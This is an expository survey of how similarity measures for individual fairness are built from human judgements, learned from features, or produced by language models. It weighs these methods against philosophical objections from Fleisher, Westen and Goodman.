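A judge can also object to decisions after they are made. Gillen and colleagues imagine a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" and flags pairs of people whom a system has treated too differently, without saying by how much. In *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024), panels of auditors, such as financial experts and ethicists, do this job. Flagging is close to how people complain about unfairness in ordinary life, but a flag shows only that a gap in treatment was too large, and it comes after the decision.

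### Building distances from comparisons

Ilvento's method gets most of its information from triplets and uses numerical answers only where it cannot avoid them. The answers come from an arbiter, a fair-minded and honest person who has no explicit biases and knows the task well enough to judge who is similar, but who does not have to describe the measure. The main version also assumes one arbiter, or several who agree on everything, and answers that are exact, consistent and stable over time. Real panels will often not meet these assumptions, and Ilvento suggests that arbiters who strongly disagree should discuss the case.

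The method works as follows:

1. Choose one person, r, as the representative.
2. Put everyone else in order of distance from r. The arbiter places each new person in the list by answering triplets of the form "Is r more similar to x or to y?", starting from the middle of the list and halving the remaining stretch each time.
3. Ask for the numerical distance from r to the first and the last person in the list. If the two numbers differ by more than a chosen margin α, split the list in half and do the same with each half. Otherwise, give everyone in that stretch the smaller of the two numbers.
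4. Estimate the distance between any two people x and y as |D(r, x) − D(r, y)|, the difference between their distances from r.

Suppose x is at distance 0.2 from r and y is at distance 0.5. The estimated distance between x and y is the difference, 0.3. The true distance cannot be smaller, because then the route from r through x to y would be shorter than 0.5, violating the triangle inequality. It can be larger, up to 0.7 if x and y lie on opposite sides of r. If the distances from r are exact, the estimate therefore never exceeds the true distance, as required for a submetric.

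The third step introduces a small error. For example, suppose α is 0.1 and eight applicants are at distances 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.28, 0.50, 0.52, 0.55 and 0.58 from r. The arbiter gives the first and last distances, 0.20 and 0.58, which differ by more than α, so the list is split in the middle. The arbiter then gives the distances on either side of the split, 0.28 and 0.50. Each half spans 0.08, so the first four applicants are all assigned 0.20 and the last four 0.50. The arbiter has given four distances for eight people, and four would also be enough for eight hundred if their distances fell into the same two clusters.

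The estimate for the fourth and fifth applicants is now 0.30, although their exact distances from r differ by only 0.22. Rounding can push an estimate above the true distance in this way, but never by more than α. Subtracting α from every estimate, and replacing negative results with zero, prevents these overestimates but also places stricter limits on the lender.

More seriously, two people at the same distance from r look identical. If x and y are both at 0.4, the estimate is 0, but the true distance could be anything up to 0.8. A second representative, s, can distinguish them. If s is at 0.1 from x and 0.7 from y, the estimate based on s is 0.6. Ilvento takes the largest estimate for each pair from any representative, which is safe because no estimate exceeds the true distance by more than the rounding error. Ignoring rounding, a representative's estimate for a pair is too low by at most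 twice its distance to the nearer person, so it helps to have representatives close to as many people as possible.

For N people and one representative, the method takes about N log N triplets. The number of numerical questions grows only with the larger of 1/α and log N. For a thousand applicants, that is roughly 10,000 triplets. If their distances from r are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and α is 0.05, halving the list five times produces 32 stretches, and the arbiter gives about 64 numbers. A complete table of pairwise distances would need 499,500 numbers.

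The savings shrink when the method needs many representatives. Ilvento illustrates the theory with a population in which 31% of people have at least 4% of the population within distance 0.1 of them. Under the formula, about 155 randomly chosen representatives are needed for a 95% chance of covering those people well. With a thousand applicants, that means about 1.5 million triplets, three times the number of pairs. There are fewer triplets than pairs only with roughly 4,000 people or more. Ilvento describes these guarantees as conservative and expects that choosing each representative based on the earlier ones would be more efficient.

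The number of numerical questions does not have to grow in the same way. Ilvento adds a question about four people, the quad query, which asks whether one pair is farther apart than another. With it, the arbiter can merge the lists for all the representatives into one and then attach numbers to the merged list. Another version lets the arbiter answer "too close to call" and give slightly wrong numbers, but the final distances then have a larger error.

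The finished measure can also contradict the arbiter. Suppose a is at distance 0.4 from r, b is at 0.3 and c is at 0.4. The estimates put a at 0 from c and 0.1 from b, so a looks more similar to c. But the arbiter may consider a more similar to b, at 0.1 from b and 0.6 from c. This does not violate individual fairness, because no estimate exceeds the arbiter's distance. Still, a panel could answer every question honestly and reject the resulting measure. Ilvento's results are mathematical proofs and were not tested with real arbiters, so it remains open whether people could answer thousands of such questions consistently.

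### Linking people who deserve the same treatment

Lahoti and colleagues collect only the links of a fairness graph, not numerical distances. Numbers are difficult to state, and they point out that background knowledge, such as the recruiter's knowledge of citation habits, is also hard to express as a numerical measure. A computer then uses the recorded features to learn a new description of each individual that places linked individuals close together and also keeps similar records close.

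People can provide the links by judging pairs directly or by sorting individuals into classes, where all members of a class are linked to each other. For groups that people find hard to compare, Lahoti and colleagues propose ranking each group separately and linking individuals who hold the same rank. They tested these ideas on three datasets, only one of which contained human judgements of the individuals.

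That dataset describes 1,993 communities in the United States, and the task was to predict which of them are violent. The judgements came from Niche.com, where current and former residents rate the safety of their neighbourhood from one to five stars. Lahoti and colleagues found reviews for about 1,500 communities, averaged the stars for each, and linked communities in the same rating class. No resident compared two places, so a link means only that two sets of residents rated their own neighbourhoods similarly, not that anyone judged the neighbourhoods to deserve similar treatment.

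Averaging many reviews reduces the effect of individual opinions, but it doesn't remove a tendency that all residents share. The researchers acknowledge that people tend to view their own area's safety favourably, and that this may bias the graph in favour of African-American neighbourhoods. Sorting communities into classes also separates some that have similar ratings. If one class ended at 3.5 stars, communities with averages of 3.4 and 3.6 would have no link, even though they are closer in rating than many pairs within a class.

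Lahoti and colleagues thought it virtually impossible for a person to compare African-American defendants in the COMPAS data with others without bringing in historical bias. They therefore ranked the two groups separately by risk and linked each defendant to those in the same band of the other group's ranking. For example, a defendant near the 70th percentile among African-Americans would be linked to defendants near the 70th percentile among everyone else.

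The rankings came from COMPAS risk scores, which stood in for human judgements. A commercial program calculates these scores from criminal records and questionnaire answers about matters such as drug use, schooling and family background, using an undisclosed method. The order within each group was therefore also computed from recorded features. The human contribution was the researchers' decision to treat people with the same rank in different groups as equal.

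That decision rests on a moral assumption that Lahoti and colleagues make explicit: anti-subordination, the aim of not prolonging a group's historical disadvantage. The decision treats people of equal rank in the two groups as similar, whatever their true risk. In these data, 55% of the African-American defendants were arrested again, compared with 41% of the others. If the whole difference comes from heavier policing or other unfair treatment, comparing ranks removes a distortion. If part of it reflects a real difference in reoffending, the links require similar treatment for people who pose different risks. The ranking cannot show which is true. The method also depends on COMPAS having ranked the members of each group correctly.

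Lahoti and colleagues measured how closely a model's predictions followed the graph by their consistency, which is 1 minus the average difference in predictions between linked individuals. On the neighbourhood data, only their method was more consistent with the residents' ratings than an ordinary model, although the competing methods also received the ratings as extra data. The improvement reduced accuracy and made predictions less consistent between neighbourhoods with similar records. One reason for the conflict is that 86% of communities without a white majority are labelled violent in the data, compared with 35% of white-majority communities, while the residents' ratings link many places in one group to places in the other.

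On the COMPAS data, the method did about as well as its competitors on accuracy and consistency with the graph. It did better on group fairness, with nearly equal error rates and shares of positive predictions for the two racial groups. The equal shares are unsurprising, because a graph that matches the two groups rank by rank in effect requires the same spread of predictions in both. They show that the method follows the graph, but they are not independent evidence that the graph is fair.

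The third dataset was an invented set of university applicants in which one group had inflated test scores. The links came from two statistical models that corrected for the inflation, and using these links made predictions more accurate and more consistent. A good human judge might achieve the same by recognising a distortion in the records, but here the researchers had built the right correction into the models that stood in for a judge.

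A partial graph often sufficed. With about 600 of the 360,000 possible ordered pairs of invented applicants, consistency was 90%. On the neighbourhood data, ratings for 10% of the training communities gave a consistency of 59%, compared with 68% for the full set. Ratings for 30 to 40% came close to the full result. New individuals need no judgements, because the learned description depends only on their recorded features. Lahoti and colleagues assume that the judges largely agree, and they expect the benefit to disappear where the judges do not.

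### What a limited number of answers can guarantee

These experiments show that a few judgements can help on particular datasets. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, ask what a few judgements can guarantee when the form of the measure is unknown. In their setting, a panel gives numerical distances for a random sample of pairs. The answers may be noisy but must be right on average, so an error that the whole panel shares would undermine the guarantee.

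No such sample can protect every pair. If the panel never considered Ana and Ben, its other answers may not determine the distance between them. Kim and colleagues therefore protect large sets of pairs instead. Their requirement, called metric multifairness, is that for each set in a chosen collection, the average difference in treatment may exceed the average distance by at most a tolerance τ.

The choice of sets determines how much protection this gives. Suppose the only set contains every pair of one member of group P and one member of group Q, and P has better credit on average. The average distance is then large, so a lender could approve everyone in P ahead of everyone in Q, including unqualified members of P ahead of qualified members of Q. To prevent this, the collection has to include finer sets, such as pairs of qualified applicants from the two groups.

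Adding sets is cheap. Apart from constants and minor factors, the number of distances that the panel has to supply is

log(|C| / δ) / (γτ²),

where |C| is the number of sets, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and γ is the smallest share of the sampled pairs that falls in any one set. With 1,000 sets, a 5% chance of failure, and both γ and τ at 0.1, this comes to about 9,900 distances. With a million sets, it is about 16,800. Greater precision costs much more, as halving τ quadruples the number. Even 9,900 answers would take about 200 people if each gave 50, as the undergraduates did, and these answers are numbers, the kind that people find hardest to give.

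If the pairs in a set are very similar on average, the guarantee also covers most of the individual pairs. For example, if the average distance in a set is 0.01 and τ is 0.01, the average difference in treatment is at most 0.02, so at most a fifth of the pairs can differ in treatment by more than 0.1. The panel does not have to know in advance which sets have such similar pairs.

Kim and colleagues also prove that their method is close to the best possible. Any method that relies on random samples needs a number of answers that grows with log |C|, or its predictions will be nearly useless. A small sample therefore can't protect every large set of pairs, so someone has to choose which sets to include. In practice, a computer has to be able to identify the sets from recorded features, for example by a short list of yes/no conditions. If the records do not distinguish a year of illness from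 a year's suspension, no set can separate the two kinds of applicant, even if the panel knew the difference when it gave its distances.

Gillen and colleagues consider a system that chooses among k candidates in each round, while a judge flags every pair whose chances of selection differed too much. If the judge's hidden measure is a Mahalanobis distance on d features, the number of rounds with a violation larger than ε is at most proportional to k²d² log(d/ε), no matter how long the system runs. With five candidates and ten features, k²d² is already 2,500. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) drops the assumption about the form of the measure and still shows that violations make up a shrinking share of all decisions. In both cases the system learns what is unfair by making unfair decisions about the people in the flagged pairs.

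## Learning a similarity measure from features and a few human judgements

People can recognise differences between applicants that no formula contains, but they cannot judge every pair. A formula can be applied to every pair once someone has decided what it should count. Many researchers therefore ask people to judge a sample of pairs, then have a computer use the recorded features to extend those judgements to all other pairs.

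Learning the measure from features can greatly reduce the number of human judgements needed. If the distance depends on ten recorded features through a fixed set of weights, 55 numbers determine the distance between every pair of applicants, including future applicants. Many judgements contribute to each weight, so one careless answer has little effect. The lender can also publish the weights so that applicants can see whether, for example, their postcode counts.

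In *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) assume that in many fields people agree more than they disagree about what is fair. They argue that a measure fitted to the cases on which people agree can therefore reduce at least the biases they all recognise.

### A distance with adjustable weights

Most of this work uses the Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis published in 1936. For two features it is

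d(x, y) = √(w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + w₂(x₂ − y₂)² + 2w₁₂(x₁ − y₁)(x₂ − y₂)).

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each feature counts, and w₁₂ sets how much the two count in combination. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and w₁₂ = 0, this is the Euclidean distance. With more features, each feature and each pair of features has its own weight. The only restriction is that the number under the root may never be negative.

Raising a single weight can change which applicant is nearest. Applicant A from the earlier example has an income of 40 (in thousands) and 10 years in work. With both weights at 1, A is at a distance of 8 from C (40, 2) and 10 from a new applicant, E (50, 10), so C is nearest. If the weight on employment rises to 4, the distance to C becomes √(4 × 8²) = 16 and the distance to E stays at 10, making E nearest. Counting employment in months instead of years has the same effect as a weight of 144. When the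 weights are learned from human answers, they depend on people's judgement about the task instead of an arbitrary choice of units.

The combined weight can place B closer to A than C is, which separate weights cannot do. Applicant B (80, 20) differs from A by more than C does on both features, so with separate weights B is farther away whatever w₁ and w₂ are. But with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 16 and w₁₂ = −4, the distance becomes the income gap minus four times the employment gap, ignoring the sign. B is then at 0 from A, and C is at 32. Under this measure, an extra 4,000 in income is normal for each extra year in work, and only departures from that pattern add to the distance.

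Some judgements still don't fit. In Dwork and colleagues' example, the gifted members of a minority study engineering and the gifted members of the majority study finance. Suppose the records contain only group and subject, each coded 0 or 1. Putting the two gifted groups at distance 0 requires w₁ + w₂ + 2w₁₂ = 0, and putting the two less gifted groups at distance 0 requires w₁ + w₂ − 2w₁₂ = 0. Only weights of zero satisfy both, and they put everyone at distance 0 from everyone else. An extra feature that marks whether students chose the subject favoured in their own culture would solve the problem, but someone has to know to add it. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* objects more generally that human judgements of similarity may not fit any metric, and are unlikely to follow a formula as simple as this one.

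### Ratings of 200 defendants

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, tried to learn such weights from real people. They recruited 29 people in the United States who reported having served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed five attention checks and spent at least 45 minutes on the survey. All 20 saw the demographics and criminal histories of the same 200 defendants from the COMPAS data. For each defendant, they rated the likelihood of another crime within two years on a five-point scale, then said whether they would grant bail and how confident they were in that decision.

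The team chose ratings over comparisons for a practical reason. Many organisations already hold records of past judgements about single cases, whereas they would have to collect answers to triplet queries from scratch. Three existing methods turned the ratings into weights:

- Large margin nearest neighbour (LMNN) pulls defendants with the same rating together and pushes those with other ratings out of the neighbourhood.
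- Mahalanobis metric for clustering (MMC) treats equal ratings as similar pairs and unequal ratings as dissimilar pairs. It then spreads the dissimilar pairs out while keeping the similar ones close.
- Least squared-residual metric learning (LSML) converts the ratings into triplets, so a defendant rated 2 should be closer to one rated 3 than to one rated 5.

LMNN and MMC ignore the order of the ratings. To them, a 4 is as different from a 5 as a 1 is.

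The researchers trained each method on 140 defendants, tested it on the other 60, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They compared the learned weights with plain Euclidean distance and with weights that correct for overlap between features, calculated only from how the features vary together. The learned measures were only slightly better than either alternative at predicting a rating from the five nearest defendants, but clearly better at putting triplets in the right order.

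These results concern risk, because nobody asked the respondents which defendants were similar. Respondents also earned ten cents for each bail decision that matched the defendant's later record and lost ten cents for each that did not, so they had a reason to predict reoffending rather than consider who deserved the same treatment. They also treated defendants with the same rating differently, on average granting bail to 43% of those they rated "likely" to reoffend and refusing the rest. Shah later asked ten annotators to judge similarity directly, using 500 pairs of defendants from each of two racial groups.

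In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced the human ratings with the COMPAS tool's own ten-point scores. Guessing would get half of the triplets wrong. At the lowest threshold, where any difference in score counted, Euclidean distance got 40% wrong and LSML got 38% or 39% wrong, depending on its settings. The reported spread was about 4 percentage points, so the improvement may be due to chance. With a threshold of four points between scores, Euclidean distance got 35% wrong and LSML got 30% or 31% wrong. Wang and colleagues call the overall improvement a large margin, which is hard to reconcile with the results at the lowest threshold. Much of the remaining error may arise because the tool also uses questionnaire answers that are missing from the published records, and no weighting of the recorded features can recover them.

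### Directions to ignore and pairs to compare

Mukherjee and colleagues developed two methods that fit a Mahalanobis distance to vectors a model has already produced, such as embeddings. The simpler one, FACE, requires groups of cases that differ only in ways that should not matter. The words "king" and "queen", for instance, differ mainly in gender. FACE finds the few directions in which the vectors vary most within these groups and removes those directions from the distance.

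For a single direction u of length 1, the squared distance between two cases that differ by z becomes

d² = ‖z‖² − (z · u)²,

where z · u measures how far the difference runs along u. Suppose the direction to ignore is (0.6, 0.8). Two cases that differ by (3, 4) are then at distance 0, because their whole difference lies along it. Two that differ by (4, −3) remain 5 apart.

A person still has to supply the groups and decide how many directions to remove. FACE can't check whether the differences within a group are irrelevant. If a lender's groups of "comparable" applicants also varied widely in savings, FACE would remove savings from the distance. Mukherjee and colleagues' limit on the error contains the term 1/(r − 1), where r is the ratio of the weakest variation that should be ignored to the strongest variation of any other kind. Collecting more examples doesn't reduce this term, which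 is 0.1 at r = 11 and 1 at r = 2. A value of 1 guarantees nothing, because the error on this scale cannot exceed 1.

The other method, EXPLORE, learns from pairs that someone has labelled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that a person calls a pair comparable with probability

2 / (1 + exp(d²)),

which is 1 at distance 0, 54% when d² is 1 and about 10% when d² is 3. It then searches for the weights that make the labels most likely. EXPLORE needs "no" labels as well as "yes" labels, but the comparable pairs do not have to be as uniform as the groups in FACE. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE where people can supply clean groups and EXPLORE where the judgements are noisy.

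Neither experiment in the paper used a panel's judgements of similarity. For word embeddings, the team declared 1,200 popular New York baby names comparable, because a task such as screening résumés should treat all names alike. For EXPLORE, they sampled 50,000 pairs of these names and added 50,000 pairs of a positive and a negative word as examples of incomparable pairs. They then tested whether European-American names were still closer than African-American names to pleasant words. In one test, the size of this association fell from 1.36 under Euclidean distance to 0.33 under FACE with 50 directions and 0.62 under EXPLORE. The harmless association of flowers, rather than insects, with pleasant words fell much less, from 1.58 to 1.27 under FACE and 1.41 under EXPLORE.

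The choice of examples and settings affected what the methods removed. FACE left a strong association between men's names and careers (1.24) when it used three directions, but increasing the number to 50 reduced the association to 0.53. None of the versions removed the association between mathematics and male terms such as pronouns. The researchers suggest adding comparable gender terms to the examples, since names alone did not cover this bias.

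Their other experiment used income records for 48,842 people. They labelled a pair of people comparable if the two were of opposite gender and their incomes were on the same side of $50,000, and incomparable if their incomes were on different sides. This rule needs no annotators, but it uses past income to judge similarity. If an employer underpaid a woman, the rule may class her as incomparable to a man who did the same work for full pay. The team also removed a direction associated with gender from the finished measure, but this does not correct the labels.

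### Simulated experts and paid workers

Olson and colleagues tested their triplet method on simulated experts. They took real records on employment, credit card default and diabetes, invented a "true" Mahalanobis distance at random for each dataset, and generated noisy answers from it. A classifier trained to be fair under the recovered distance was almost equally fair under the invented one, with scores that differed by less than 1%. So the method works if people answer as the model assumes, but the tests used a great many answers. With 120 invented individuals, the team sampled half of all possible triplets, roughly 840,000, although 120 individuals make only 7,140 pairs.

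Judgements from real people are harder to generalize from. In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) collected judgements about moderating online comments. They altered comments to mention a different demographic group, creating a pool of 100,000 pairs, and asked paid workers whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment in a pair but not the other. Some changes alter a comment's meaning, as when a film is called "so gay", which is an insult, instead of "so old", which is harmless. Those two comments do not deserve the same treatment.

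The team used 5,490 labelled pairs to train a language model, BERT, to predict the judgement for the rest. They tested it on 500 new pairs, each judged by five workers. The model agreed with the majority on 87% of the pairs where most workers wanted equal treatment, but on only 47% of those where most accepted a difference. Its overall accuracy was 78.3%, slightly below the 78.8% from always answering "treat them the same". Unreliable labels were part of the problem. The team collected two more answers for 500 pairs that were especially likely to be labelled wrongly, and the majority reversed the original answer for 47% of them.

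The form of the measure may also matter. In a side test with artificial labels, Dorner and colleagues applied a formula much like the Mahalanobis distance to BERT's vectors for the two comments. It scored 50.7%, where guessing gives 50%. A version of BERT that read both comments together scored 86.7%. For text, a fixed set of weights may miss distinctions that a more flexible model can learn, but such a model is harder to inspect than a list of weights.

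### Spreading a few known similarities through a network

FairExpand, the December 2025 method of Salganik and colleagues, starts with far fewer judgements. It assumes that experts have identified only 20 to 50 similar pairs in a whole network, and it adds further pairs in repeated rounds:

1. A neural network learns to classify the individuals, with a penalty for giving different outputs to pairs known to be similar.
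2. A second network uses those outputs to predict which other pairs are similar. It treats an unlisted pair as unknown, not as dissimilar.
3. The method adds ten new links, eight of them the most probable according to the predictions and two chosen at random.
4. The first network trains again with the larger set of links. The whole cycle runs 15 times.

Without the random links, the predictor keeps linking individuals who already have known matches and never reaches the rest of the network.

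Salganik and colleagues tested the method on networks of citations, co-authors, purchases and Flickr images. The table shows the InFoRM bias, where lower is fairer, with classification performance (F1, where 1 is perfect) in brackets.

| Network | Ordinary model | Penalty on known pairs only | FairExpand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor | 32,624 (0.92) | 8,021 (0.88) | 2,780 (0.78) |
| Amazon | 62,277 (0.93) | 8,982 (0.85) | 5,712 (0.81) |
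| Flickr | 10,506 (0.51) | 906 (0.38) | 41 (0.42) |
| Pubmed | 2,094 (0.87) | 1,526 (0.86) | 1,425 (0.86) |
| Cora | 360 (0.86) | 239 (0.85) | 261 (0.85) |
| Citeseer | 111 (0.76) | 126 (0.75) | 77 (0.76) |

FairExpand had the lower bias on five of the six networks, though on the co-author network it lost much more accuracy. It also had the best overall score on five networks, with accuracy weighted at 70% and the reduction in bias at 30%.

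Much of the improvement came from the random links. On the Amazon network, spreading similarities by prediction alone reduced the bias only from 8,982 to 8,467, while making a fifth of the new links random reduced it to 5,712. Random links seldom join similar individuals, since similar pairs are rare. On the Cora network, only 177 training pairs had a cosine above the cut-off of 0.4. But linking any two individuals pulls their outputs together, and the bias score falls whenever outputs move closer, even if the method has linked the wrong pairs. The lower bias is therefore weak evidence that FairExpand correctly inferred who is similar.

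The cosine scores that stood in for expert judgements had to exceed 0.9 for Amazon but only 0.4 for Cora and Citeseer, because those two networks had too few closely matching pairs. The standard for "similar" therefore differed between networks for reasons unrelated to fairness. To address one weakness of such tests, Salganik and colleagues used half of the features to define similarity and the other half to train the model. Bias still fell, from 2,214 to 1,106 on Pubmed, with no loss of accuracy. But both halves came from the same records, so an error throughout the records would affect both.

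With real experts, the method could spread errors from either the judgements or the features. The predictor would base further links on a wrong judgement. Because it uses the features to choose those links, it could also extend a correct judgement to the wrong people. Suppose an admissions officer rightly links an applicant who missed a year through illness to one with an unbroken record. If the file shows only a gap, the predictor may then wrongly link applicants who missed a year because of a suspension to applicants with unbroken records.

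### Language models as judges

A language model could answer many more questions than a panel, and some recent work comes close to using one as an arbiter. Dorner and colleagues had GPT-3 write some of the altered comments but left the judging to people. In *Metric-Fair Prompting*, by Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied defendants), the model itself judged similarity when it wrote that the age difference between the two appendectomy patients did not matter for the diagnosis. The team did not test how good such judgements were. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) has a model compare groups of texts two at a time, to detect bias between demographic groups rather than to decide which individuals are alike.

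In *Beyond the Name* (2026), an audit of hiring decisions, language models compared pairs of résumés that carried different ethnic and cultural cues. When the instructions allowed a tie, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of cases, which may often have been correct. When required to choose, the models mostly picked whichever candidate came first. A triplet query also requires a choice, so a model with the same tendency might rate Ana as more similar to Ben than to Chloe only because Ben's name came first.

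## The view that no similarity measure can settle what is fair

Some philosophers doubt that any similarity measure, whether it comes from a formula, a panel or a mixture of the two, could settle what is fair. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) argues against the claim, made by supporters of individual fairness, that treating similar people similarly is the definition of fairness and therefore deserves priority over other tests. Fleisher would still keep individual fairness, and accepts that a clear violation of it is evidence that a decision is unfair.

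### Treating everyone equally badly

Fleisher argues that similar treatment can't be the definition of fairness, because a decision can treat similar people similarly and still be unfair. He gives two examples. In Universal Rejection, a system advises a university to refuse every applicant. Everyone gets the same treatment, but applicants who could have succeeded at university can rightly complain. In High Risk, a system gives similar defendants similar scores for their risk of reoffending. Its makers then raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason, so similar defendants still get similar scores.

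The same method works for the loan applicants Ana, Ben and Chloe, whose approval chances of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.20 satisfied the rule. If the lender takes 0.20 off each, the chances become 0.60, 0.55 and 0. The gaps between them do not change, so the rule still holds. The version of the rule that limits ratios would forbid this cut, because Chloe's chance falls to zero and Ana's does not, but it would still let the lender refuse everyone.

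Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker choose among the permitted policies according to its own interests. A lender that profits from good loans has a reason not to refuse everyone. But people may blame a court when a released defendant reoffends and not when it detains someone needlessly. Such a court has a reason to prefer inflated risk scores, and the fairness rule does not prevent it from using them.

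A defender could say that refusing everyone is unjust or harmful but not unfair. Fleisher replies that in John Rawls's influential theory justice is fairness, and that many philosophers think treatment is fair only if one can justify it to the person affected. And no one would correct a rejected applicant who called the refusal unfair. Someone who thinks fairness is only about comparisons can reject these arguments, but must then admit that a perfectly fair system may be indefensible. Improving the measure does not help, because Universal Rejection passes under every measure, whether it comes from a formula or a panel. Similar treatment is therefore at most a necessary condition for fairness.

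### The moral judgements behind the measure

Fleisher's argument about prior moral judgements concerns what goes into the measure:

1. Nobody can apply the fairness rule without knowing the distances between people.
2. Those distances should reflect only the differences that it is fair to count, with the weight that it is fair to give them.
3. The idea of similarity does not determine which differences these are.
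4. Someone therefore has to make judgements about fairness before building the measure.
5. A definition of fairness that depends on earlier judgements about fairness is circular.

Suppose two university applicants have similar grades and test scores and come from the same school, but one has a less wealthy family. A measure that ignores wealth puts them at distance 0.01. Under this measure, a system that gives them admission chances of 0.9 and 0.7 breaks the rule. If the measure counted wealth and put them 0.2 apart, the same system would pass. The formula gives no reason to prefer either measure.

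Fleisher uses two cases to show that facts about what predicts success at a task are not enough to decide what the similarity measure should count. In Discriminatory Admissions, a system learns from a university's past decisions to prefer white applicants to black applicants with equivalent records. It is highly accurate at choosing successful students, because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. In Affirmative Action, another university adds points to black applicants' SAT scores, since the test may be biased and these students typically have less access to preparation. Its system learns to admit more of them. An appropriate measure for this university would treat a white applicant with a score of 1400 as similar to a black applicant with 1250.

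Each system can satisfy the rule under some measure, and both measures take account of race. Fleisher considers the first system unfair and the second fair, or at least less unfair. Someone who opposes affirmative action would disagree about the second system, but that would also be a moral judgement.

For the same reason, a measure built for another purpose may not be suitable. Fleisher doubts, for instance, that AALIM, the heart-patient project, includes the moral judgements that a fairness measure needs.

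### Older objections to "treat like cases alike"

The legal scholar Peter Westen made a similar argument about equality in general in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). He argued that the principle of treating likes alike has no content until someone adds outside values, and is superfluous afterwards. Burton, in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* (1982), sets out the steps of this argument before criticising them. The principle would apply to nobody if "alike" meant alike in every respect, and would require the same treatment for everyone if it meant alike in some respect, since any two people have something in common. It must therefore concern people who are alike in a morally relevant respect, and identifying that respect takes a moral standard. Once the standard prescribes a treatment for each person, following it already treats like people alike. Westen concluded that equality "should be banished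 from moral and legal discourse as an explanatory norm".

Only half of this argument applies to individual fairness. A similarity measure does need values from outside, but the fairness rule is still needed once the measure exists. Westen's moral standard determines how each person should be treated, whereas a measure gives only the distances between people. The fairness rule turns those distances into limits on how differently people may be treated.

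Burton objects that legal rules are as empty, in Westen's sense, as equality is. The US Constitution protects "the freedom of speech", but those words do not settle whether a state may punish someone for hanging its governor in effigy. A court has to decide whether the act is more like a speech criticising the governor or more like a real hanging. If the need for such judgements discredits equality, it discredits rules too, and legal reasoning becomes impossible. Against other critics, who thought that equality has moral content of its own, Westen maintained in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals* (1983) that equality is empty because of its meaning.

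If Burton is right, people can compare cases without a finished moral standard, and can work one out by doing so. Jung, Kearns and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they ask people to judge pairs of defendants without asking for a rule. This helps explain how a panel could supply a measure, but the circularity remains, because the panel's answers are themselves judgements about fairness.

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman attacked the idea of similarity itself, calling it "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". One of his arguments is that counting shared properties can never show that one pair of things is more similar than another. Suppose that having a property means belonging to a class of things, and that any collection of things forms a class. If Ana, Ben and Chloe were the only things in the universe, Ana and Ben would share exactly two classes,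 one containing just the two of them and one containing all three. Ana and Chloe would also share exactly two. With n things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² classes.

Someone has to decide which properties matter, and which ones do depends on the circumstances. At an airport, a pilot cares about how much the bags weigh, while a passenger cares about where the bags are going and who owns them. In another of Goodman's examples, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, which is also colourless, and a third holds water with a drop of red dye. To a thirsty person, the first and third are similar. And once we say that two people have the same income, calling them similar in that respect adds nothing.

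Goodman accepted that similarity is clear enough when the context is narrow, and individual fairness narrows the context by specifying a task. But two loan officers can agree on the task and still disagree about how much a steady job should offset a low income. *Similarity After Goodman* (2011) draws on psychological accounts of similarity to argue that Goodman's insights do not justify dismissing the idea. One, by Amos Tversky, compares sets of features, and another, by Peter Gärdenfors, treats similarity geometrically. Such accounts can make similarity scientifically respectable, but they do not establish which similarities a lender can fairly act on.

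Goodman also doubted that experiments uncover a measure that already exists. Goodman wrote that when psychologists build a map of colours or tones from people's comparisons, the results "create rather than reflect a measure of sensory similarity". A panel that answers thousands of triplet queries about loan applicants may likewise be creating a measure, since its members may have had no settled distances in mind beforehand.

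### Values without a common scale

Even a committee that knows which values matter may be unable to combine them into one number. In Fleisher's example, Hard Admissions Choice, Bridget and Claire have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the SAT. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The committee values both community and intellectual achievement and cannot choose. It then learns that Claire retook the test and scored 1320. Claire's application is now slightly better than before, but the committee may reasonably remain undecided.

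If the two applicants had been exactly equal at first, any improvement should have settled the choice. Philosophers call such values incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. To show what this does to a distance, Fleisher adds an ideal applicant, Alice (A), and writes C+ for Claire with the higher score. Since the committee cannot choose between Bridget (B) and either version of Claire, all must be equally far from Alice, but the improved Claire must also be closer than the original:

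d(A, B) = d(A, C)

d(A, B) = d(A, C+)

d(A, C+) < d(A, C)

The first two lines imply that d(A, C+) equals d(A, C), which contradicts the third. Fleisher concludes that no real-valued measure can represent the case.

The weak step in the argument is the assumption that if the committee can't choose between two applicants, they must be equally far from the ideal applicant. This treats distance as a score of merit, but individual fairness doesn't require the measure to rank anyone. A measure could put each version of Claire 0.40 from Bridget and the two versions 0.01 from each other. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality and leave open who is the better applicant. Fleisher says the ideal applicant only makes the argument easier to state, but without one, the contradiction doesn't follow from the committee's indecision.

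A less formal worry remains, because someone still has to choose 0.40 rather than 0.20 or 0.60, and so decide how large a difference in treatment the contrast between charity work and science prizes can justify. If the values have no common scale, that choice may have no correct answer. The contradiction does apply directly to measures that reduce each person to a single quality score, such as a credit score or a star rating.

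Fleisher considers replacing the distance with a partial ranking of how similar people are, and finds the idea promising but says it has two drawbacks. The ranking would have to treat Bridget and both versions of Claire as tied, although one version of Claire is clearly better than the other. It also wouldn't show how large the differences between people are, so it could place only weaker limits on their treatment.

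### What a supplied measure can still do

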